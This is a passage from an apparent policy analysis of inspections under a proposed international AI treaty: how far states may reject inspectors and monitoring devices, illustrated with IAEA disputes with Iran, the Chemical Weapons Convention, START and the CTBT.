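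Any trained technician could make these repairs, but some repairs would be urgent. If a site's whole monitoring system failed for two weeks, a company could complete nearly all of the earlier example's 14.5-day training run unobserved. Having technicians live near the site would help, as long as the state treated them decently. In the November 2021 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2021) complained of "excessively invasive physical searches" of inspectors at Iranian nuclear facilities. A state could drive technicians away with treatment like that without formally objecting to any of them.

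### Work that needs particular people

Investigating an alarm takes skill and independence. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the evidence is ambiguous, the inspectorate could ask for an explanation, conduct a focused investigation or demand that the company pause the cluster. A pause could cost the company a lot, so the investigator has to be good at telling a violation from a harmless mistake. Other governments also have to believe the result. For interviews with staff, Baker and colleagues mention that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries.

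Specialists could do much of this work from abroad, which may be the greatest advantage of remote checks when a state is trying to weaken the inspectorate by rejecting inspectors. Under paragraph 2 of the chemical annex, a rejected inspector may not take part in verification on the state's territory or in any other place under its control, which seems to leave the inspector free to analyse data at headquarters. But paragraph 3 reserves verification activities for designated inspectors, so an AI treaty should say explicitly that analysts at headquarters do not need the inspected state's approval. The six log readers whom Country B rejected could then study its logs without entering the country.

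Country B might respond by refusing to let the logs leave. This would be reasonable, because analysts who choose new tests as they go learn something about the company from each result. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information the analysts receive, or even physically isolating those who agree to it. Iran has raised a similar worry about data held abroad. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA stressing that the agency's work in Iran must remain confidential, the Associated Press reported in November 2026.

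Undeclared sites have no monitoring devices, so inspectors have to visit them. Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go but may not show what is there. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree.

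Inspectors may know little about even a declared site until they visit it. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to go there the next day, but Israel began bombing. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. By November 2026 it had become "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

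A technician could check whether a suspicious building contained AI chips, but only a specialist could work out what the chips had been doing. Inspectors' independence probably matters more for these visits than for any other task, because a visit implies an accusation. Inspectors could prevent some disputes by looking for hidden rooms while a data centre is being built, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

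Judging whether a model is dangerous requires the scarcest skill. Software can run fixed tests, but someone has to foresee what to test for. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was still so young that many important properties might remain impossible to verify, even with secure equipment. Much would therefore depend on the judgement of a few experts, and on whether governments trusted them. If those experts could test the model on guarded machines in a third country, the inspected state could not block them by refusing them entry. But the model's developer would have to send a valuable model abroad, at least in encrypted form.

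### Objections to equipment

A state that can no longer exclude the specialists may try to block their instruments instead. It could question who designed, built and certified the instruments and who will repair them, often with good reason.

Publishing a device's design lets both sides look for hidden functions, but it may also help a state find ways to deceive the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential. The state could then fairly object to the confidential part.

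A state may also distrust the manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart point out that the processor guarding a chip's sealed enclosure can be much simpler than a leading AI chip. So more factories could probably make it, including some in countries that both sides trust.

Certification is difficult because it means checking that the finished device matches the approved design. To check a processor thoroughly, specialists strip it layer by layer and scan each layer under a microscope, which destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. A device may need to be certified again after repairs, because anyone who opens it could alter it, and both sides would want to watch the repairs.

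An objection to a device can disrupt monitoring far more than an objection to a person. Country B had to reject six people to exclude every log reader. If all its data centres used the same model of sensor, a single objection to it would stop this form of monitoring throughout the country.

### The chemical convention's rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states much less freedom to reject inspection equipment than to reject inspectors. Under paragraph 27 of Part II, the secretariat draws up a list of equipment and the conference of all member states approves it. An inspected state may not restrict items on the list that the secretariat considers necessary for an inspection. Paragraph 28 keeps the equipment in the secretariat's custody and requires protection against unauthorised alteration.

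Paragraph 29 lets the state examine the equipment at the point of entry, with members of the inspection team present and within the inspection's normal time limits. The state may exclude an item only if it does not match its approved description or lacks the documents and devices that authenticate it. A state has 30 days to reject a newly proposed chemist and need not give a reason, but it must admit the chemist's instruments if they meet these requirements.

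An AI treaty could usefully copy the approved list of sensors. Members would argue about each type of sensor once, before any inspection, and no single state could veto it later. The rules on custody and identification would need more work.

Chemical inspectors can take their instruments with them when they leave, while a sensor may spend years in a building the state controls. Seals and cameras could protect it between visits, but the secretariat would not really have custody of it.

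Identification is also harder, because an altered chip may look exactly like an approved one. An official can compare an instrument with its description and serial number, but to detect an altered chip the state would have to take some devices apart. Suppose the secretariat delivers 1,050 sensors for a site that needs 1,000, and the state picks 50 at random to dismantle. If someone had altered 53 of the 1,050, about 5%, the state would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If someone had altered only one, the chance would be about 5%.

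Someone could steal a secret with just one altered sensor, so the state would also need physical limits on what the sensors can transmit. Baker and colleagues suggest disconnecting them from the internet in many cases. This would also make it harder for an outsider to sabotage many sensors at once, but technicians would have to collect some of the data in person.

Software updates are another complication, because they change a device after the members have approved it. Treating every update as new equipment would be safest for the state but could leave a known security flaw unfixed for months. A treaty could let urgent fixes take effect once the state has examined the new code, with the members reviewing them later.

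A state might also have good reason to distrust one manufacturer. The treaty could approve at least two designs for each purpose, made in different countries, and let the state choose between them but not refuse both. If it could refuse both, the inspectors would have few alternatives. Paragraph 30 of the chemical annex lets inspectors ask to use equipment already at the site, but the state has to comply only "to the extent it can", and an AI company's own equipment is what the inspectors need to check.

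### Iran's restrictions on cameras and data

Iran's dispute with the IAEA over cameras shows why a rule on admitting equipment is not enough. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency used cameras to monitor Iran's centrifuge production and other activities. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped implementing it altogether, and the agency lost regular access to its equipment.

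Under a temporary agreement meant to preserve the record, the cameras could keep recording, but Iran would not let the agency see the images until other countries lifted sanctions. In December 2021 Iran repeated this condition for images from a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, according to AFP's *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end* (2021).

By then the record from Karaj already had a gap. An apparent sabotage attack on 23 June 2021 had damaged the workshop's cameras, and Iran had removed them. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that when Iran finally let the agency examine them on 4 September, one camera's data storage unit was missing. Iran alleged that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the sabotage. Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, reports that Iran gave no evidence for this claim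 and that the IAEA denied it.

The two sides reached an agreement in December. The IAEA would let Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera on 19 December, with inspectors present, and would reinstall cameras at Karaj by the end of the month (IAEA, 2021). This resembled the chemical convention's procedure, except that the examination came almost six months after the attack. The agreement did not resolve the dispute over the data. An Iranian official said the memory cards would be under seal and the agency could not see what was on them (IRNA, 2021).

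On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The next day Grossi announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras, which left about 40 in the country, according to Dawn's *Iran’s removal of cameras may deal ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear talks*. He said the agency had three or four weeks before it lost its continuous record of Iran's activities.

The cameras were not put back in time. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency lost track of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made and still held, and of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency concluded that it could never recover this knowledge.

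Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in Iran's declared enrichment plants, which held more than 20,000 before the bombing of June 2025. But they could not know how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 centrifuge parts while no camera is recording, and the state later declares 900. Inspectors who return and count 900 cannot tell from that count that another 100 exist. They can compare the figure with records of raw material purchases, but the state may have falsified those too.

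More inspectors would not have helped much. In September 2025 the IAEA still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran, but since the bombing they had been able to enter only the Bushehr power plant.

A gap in AI monitoring could be just as hard to fill. Counting chips does not reveal what they computed last month, and a company can copy a finished model onto disks and move it elsewhere. The network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would also be vulnerable to what Iran did. The company keeps the original data, and if the government ordered it to withhold that data, the inspectorate could not check its fingerprints of the traffic against it.

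A treaty could require companies to store an encrypted copy of the record in a third country. The state, the inspectorate and a neutral government could each hold part of the key, and any two parts would be enough to decrypt the copy. The state would have to trust the neutral government with its companies' secrets, but it could not destroy the record or block access to it on its own.

Under a rule like paragraph 29, Iran could not have refused the new Karaj cameras once it had confirmed that they matched their description. But the rule would not have required Iran to keep cameras running under a deal it had abandoned, or to hand over their images. An AI treaty would need to separately require that approved devices stay in place and that their data reach the inspectorate on schedule. Any interruption would then be a breach that other governments could see within days, although a state could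 still leave the treaty.

### Using inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart see less need to wait for better devices because, they argue, greater physical access "can often substitute" for technology that is not ready. To track AI chips, for example, inspectors could visit declared data centres, check samples of the chips and install security cameras. Governments could start this at once, whereas in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away.

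Their caution looks justified two years later. Ansari cites an estimate that comparable security features will not be in widespread use until the 2030s. Some of the technology that could replace inspectors would also need them first, because fitting secure enclosures to existing chips requires temporary physical access to the chips.

With physical access, technicians can even replace some specialists. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out relatively little. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then answer questions but could not efficiently train a model together. An inspector would check the connections without needing to see any code.

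This would work better for a treaty that restricted only very large training runs. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 128 chips could complete 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a little over two days, reaching the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval. They could reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft's upper limit, in about 226 days.

The argument for substitution also assumes that governments want the agreement to work. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the access would be politically difficult, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres because companies can spread training across several sites. A state that objected freely to inspectors could weaken this system while no devices were ready to replace them. Substitution is safest for counting, sealing and checking connections, where the secretariat can send another inspector.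 It does not help if the missing technology was meant to replace the inspectors who read logs and the state has rejected them too.

### How devices change the value of an objection

With working devices, a state would gain less by rejecting some inspectors and more by rejecting others.

| Task | Dependence on particular inspectors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking seals | Lower | Cameras reduce the number of visits, and most technicians can make the rest |
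| Reading routine logs | Much lower | Machines or analysts abroad can do it |
| Installing and replacing devices | Slightly higher | The work is new and sometimes urgent, but many people can learn it |
| Calibrating and certifying devices | Much higher | One mistake can affect years of data |
| Investigating alarms | Higher | Fewer visits, but each depends on an expert's judgement |
| Visiting undeclared sites | About the same | There are no devices there |
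| Judging dangerous capabilities | Lower if experts can test models abroad | The state cannot keep them out by refusing entry |

The secretariat can certify most devices in its own laboratory, but someone has to calibrate them in the data centre. Country B would therefore have less reason to reject log readers and more reason to reject the few people who could calibrate the sensors. If the inspectorate had only six of these specialists, Country B would again need just six objections to exclude them all. An AI treaty that relies on devices should treat calibration as a separate skill when it limits objections, even if each site needs the specialists for only a few days a year.

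## Whether states would accept limits on their right to object

One argument against limiting objections is that the states the limit most needs to bind would refuse to sign the treaty. It has three premises: a treaty on frontier AI needs the countries that build the most advanced models, those countries will not admit inspectors they distrust, and a limit on objections would force them to. The conclusion is that they would stay out, and that a treaty with a broad veto would be better than a stricter one without them. This conclusion depends on all three premises, but only the first is clearly true.

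### Which states the treaty needs

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries paused and no one else did, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to reach today's frontier.

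A treaty without the United States or China would achieve little, so each can effectively veto its terms. Most other governments have less power to insist on a broad right to object. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if those offers fail.

However, a leading state may stay out of the treaty for reasons other than the rules on inspectors. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a country expecting its lead to become lasting and decisive has no incentive to accept monitoring, because monitoring would warn its rival. Such a country would stay out even if it could freely reject inspectors. A country unsure of keeping its lead has something to gain from inspecting its rival, and might in return accept some inspectors it would rather reject.

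### Rivals that admitted each other's inspectors

In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted narrow grounds for objecting to each other's inspectors, though they had good reason to distrust them. Each side's inspectors had to be its own citizens, according to the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors and change up to 30 names every three weeks. The lists gave names, dates and places of birth, and passport numbers, but not careers. Neither side could refuse a newly listed inspector merely on suspicion of spying. For many inspections, the team could arrive on 16 hours' notice.

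The Soviet Union had once been far less willing to accept inspections. It rejected them under the SALT I agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The IAEA's members also came to accept more intrusive inspections over time. In the agency's early years, governments would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty, but these later became an important part of the system.

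Governments agreed to IAEA inspections partly because they won concessions. Japan pressed for especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspectors too. An AI treaty would probably also need the United States and China to accept whatever limits they asked of others.

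Some concessions did lasting damage. The IAEA's standard agreements gave inspectors little ability to find secret facilities, and Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built some without the agency noticing. After Iraq's programme was discovered in 1991, governments drew up stronger rules, but each state had to ratify them separately. If an AI treaty began with a broad veto to attract members, a state could keep that veto by not ratifying a stricter rule. Writing the later limit into the original text would be safer. For example, the treaty could let states reject up to a third of the inspectors with each skill for the first three years and up to a fifth after that.

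These precedents are better evidence about inspection in general than about the choice of inspectors. Baker lists many pressures on the negotiators, including secrecy, cost and sovereignty, but not the right to reject individuals, which the IAEA's standard agreement left almost untouched. START I did restrict that right, but its inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, and the host could cover the parts that carried warheads. An AI inspector who reads training code would learn far more. Both sides remained free to reject resident monitors under START I, which suggests that governments would most strongly resist limits on their right to reject the inspectors who see the most. In an AI treaty, those are the specialists who read code and logs, and they are also the inspectors the treaty most needs to protect from objections.

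### The test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet negotiators offered two or three inspections a year and refused eight to ten, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

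President Kennedy eventually came down to seven inspections. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that some participants saw five as the logical compromise, but apparently neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, claiming that the West would use inspections for espionage. He told the American and British envoys on 15 July that he would permit none, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty they concluded that summer left underground testing legal and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which governments could detect from outside. Talks on AI could end in a similarly narrow treaty, covering only what satellites and foreign intelligence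 can detect.

Khrushchev's refusal covered all inspectors, whoever they were. It is good evidence that fear of espionage can prevent an inspection scheme, but it does not show that a state willing to accept inspections would reject a treaty because it limited the state's right to object to particular inspectors.

The two sides hardly discussed who the inspectors would be. An American paper from January proposed that Americans and Britons make up half of each team visiting the Soviet Union, with the rest from countries allied to neither side. Teams visiting the United States would be half Soviet and have a Soviet leader. The Americans were also willing to let an international official choose each team from many countries, excluding only the host's citizens. They invited Soviet comments, but the negotiators never came close to agreeing on procedures. The National Academies find it difficult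 to judge whether they could have agreed.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over who would staff the permanent seismic stations in each country. In 1961 the United States wanted foreigners to run them, while the Soviet Union wanted almost entirely its own people. The Americans later accepted a Soviet proposal for automatic stations, which ended the dispute over nationality. The two sides then disagreed about the number of stations. The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States insisted on eight to ten.

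William Foster, who led the American side in January, warned that it would be "futile" to agree on a quota of inspections if other parts of the procedure could block the visits. A broad right to reject inspectors could block them.

### Protections that could replace a broad veto

A limit on objections forces a state to admit inspectors it distrusts only if it distrusts more of them than it may reject. If a government may reject three of 15 chip specialists and suspects only two, it can still exclude both. But a government that suspects every citizen of a rival country would have to admit some of them, and would want to control what they could see and take away.

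Commercial secrets need protection too. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method over similar concerns, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Belfield recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of AI chips, which would expose fewer companies but leave smaller clusters unchecked.

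Escorts are the simplest protection for the host state. Under the CTBT, the host's representatives may watch everything the inspectors do, as long as this doesn't delay the work. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, let escorts decide how inspectors travelled and record complaints about them in the inspection report. Escorts can stop an inspector from copying a file or planting a device, but they can't stop an inspector from remembering a training method.

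Confidentiality duties govern how inspectors handle the information they learn. FAS explains that CTBT inspectors may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the inspection, and that the host may examine their photographs and keep any that show unrelated sensitive sites. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency disclosing confidential safeguards information since 1970. This is encouraging, but the IAEA was judging its own record, and successful spying would have gone undetected.

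The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would make inspectors' duties of confidentiality less reassuring, because the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an inspector put an American company's training method in a report, the Chinese government would receive it even if no Chinese citizen had been on the team. The technical body would need the power to withhold trade secrets before either government could rely on confidentiality instead of a veto.

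Managed access lets a state hide unrelated secrets while proving that it is obeying the treaty. Under the CTBT, the host may cover sensitive equipment, limit measurements and declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each. Together, these sites may cover up to 50 square kilometres, which is 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors can still set up instruments at the edge of a restricted site, and some of them may enter if they show that they cannot do their work from outside. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way, but it makes the final decision on access.

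An AI treaty could not safely copy the 5% rule. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the rule would exempt 500, which could complete 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 14 hours at the speed assumed in the earlier examples. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval at that point. A nuclear explosion can leave radioactivity and aftershocks that instruments detect from a distance, but little beyond power use can be detected from outside a closed room of chips. The host should be able to cover screens, documents and unrelated equipment, but every chip should stay under some form of monitoring. The host should not have the final say over managed access, because it could then use it as another veto.

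The table compares how well each protection addresses the usual reasons for objecting to an inspector. It includes the CTBT's ban on inspectors from the countries involved in a dispute.

| Protection | Fear of espionage | Fear of bias | Fear for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts | Stop theft and planted devices, but not memory | Provide a witness to the inspectors' conduct | Little help once an inspector is reading code |
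| Confidentiality duties | Little help against a trained spy | No help | Useful if the duties continue after the inspector leaves the job |
| Managed access | Strong for secrets unrelated to the inspection | No help | Strong when inspectors count chips, weak when they review code |
| Excluding interested nationals | Removes the most obvious suspects | Strong | Little help, because anyone may have worked for a competitor |

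None of the protections in the table works well when an inspector has to read a company's training code, so a state has a good case for keeping some right to object to those inspectors, along with rules on conflicts of interest and later employment. Its case for a broad veto over inspectors who count chips or check seals is much weaker.

### Excluding American and Chinese inspectors

Paragraph 9 of the CTBT's inspection rules bars citizens of both the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team. FAS says this is meant to keep inspections objective and avoid any appearance of favouritism. The rule applies automatically, so a state does not have to accuse anyone of spying or use up an objection.

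In AI, the rule would exclude many of the specialists the inspectorate needs whenever the United States asked for an inspection in China, or the reverse. All six companies whose technical contributors Scher and colleagues counted are American or Chinese. These companies also employ people from other countries, so some people with frontier experience would remain eligible, but the inspectorate would have to find its specialists among a minority of the companies' staff. China might also trust a British or Japanese citizen who had worked for OpenAI little more than an American.

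Suppose the 15 chip specialists include six Americans, four Chinese and five people from other countries. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China, only those five would be eligible, enough for two teams of two. If China could reject a fifth of all 15 specialists, it could remove three of the five and leave only one team. The treaty should therefore calculate the limit on objections after excluding nationals of the two states involved. China could then reject only one of the five, leaving enough people for two teams.

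Routine inspections have no requesting state, so the rule would exclude only the host's citizens. For a routine inspection in China, 11 specialists would remain eligible before any objections. The United States could make the same 11 eligible for a challenge inspection by persuading Japan to request it, assuming none of the specialists were Japanese. To prevent this, a treaty could let the inspected state name one rival whose citizens would be ineligible for challenge inspections, whichever state made the request. This would be a limited veto over a nationality, and the inspectorate could plan for it.

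Governments may also distrust a report by a team that included none of their own people. The CTBT partly addresses this by letting the requesting state send an observer to follow the inspection, make recommendations and contact an embassy, but the inspected state can refuse to admit the observer. An AI treaty could require the inspected state to accept an observer from a short list and let specialists excluded from the team analyse the evidence at headquarters.

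START I did the opposite and required inspectors from the rival country. Scher and colleagues partly follow this approach in their draft, which suggests that the United States and China could interview each other's AI researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. This would provide more expertise than a neutral team, but only if both governments allowed such access. If they refuse, excluding both nationalities from challenge inspections seems a reasonable fallback, provided the inspectorate has first trained enough specialists from other countries.

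### Leaving the treaty instead of objecting

A state that cannot reject an inspector can still leave the treaty. The right to leave may make strict rules easier to accept, because a government that later regrets them can lawfully withdraw. Finke argues that a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and recommends letting a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

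Finke chose four months so that if a country that had not signed started building a large data centre, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

The 12-month withdrawal period in the draft by Scher and colleagues benefits the members that stay. During that year, the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or disable them permanently, under supervision. After the year ends, other states could still act against it, including by force, if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce.

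Inspectors are especially important during the four-month notice period before a state withdraws, which is long enough for eight training runs like the 14.5-day example. Under the draft, the departing state could refuse to approve the inspectors for any challenge inspection. A treaty should therefore freeze the list of inspectors when a state gives notice and allow new objections only for proven misconduct.

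An open withdrawal is easier for other governments to recognise than gradual obstruction, because it has a date and a stated reason. But states can break off inspections without withdrawing. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, and the United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues. In February Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The United States took about five months after the halt to make its accusation, while the IAEA's Board took almost nine months to ask Iran to reinstate the specialists it had lawfully removed. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and neither response restored the inspections.

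A clear response to a withdrawal can also fail, so partial inspection can be better than outright withdrawal. North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and UN sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. Iran, by contrast, stayed in the treaty after removing the specialists, and the IAEA continued to measure nearly all of its most highly enriched uranium for 21 months.

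Strict limits on objections are therefore worthwhile only if they do not cause too many states to leave. Suppose that inspections would catch 60% of violations in a country with a broad veto and 90% with strict limits, but none if the country left. Inspections would catch more violations on average under strict limits as long as the chance that the limits made the country leave was below one third. The acceptable risk would be much lower for the United States or China, because the treaty could end for everyone if either left.
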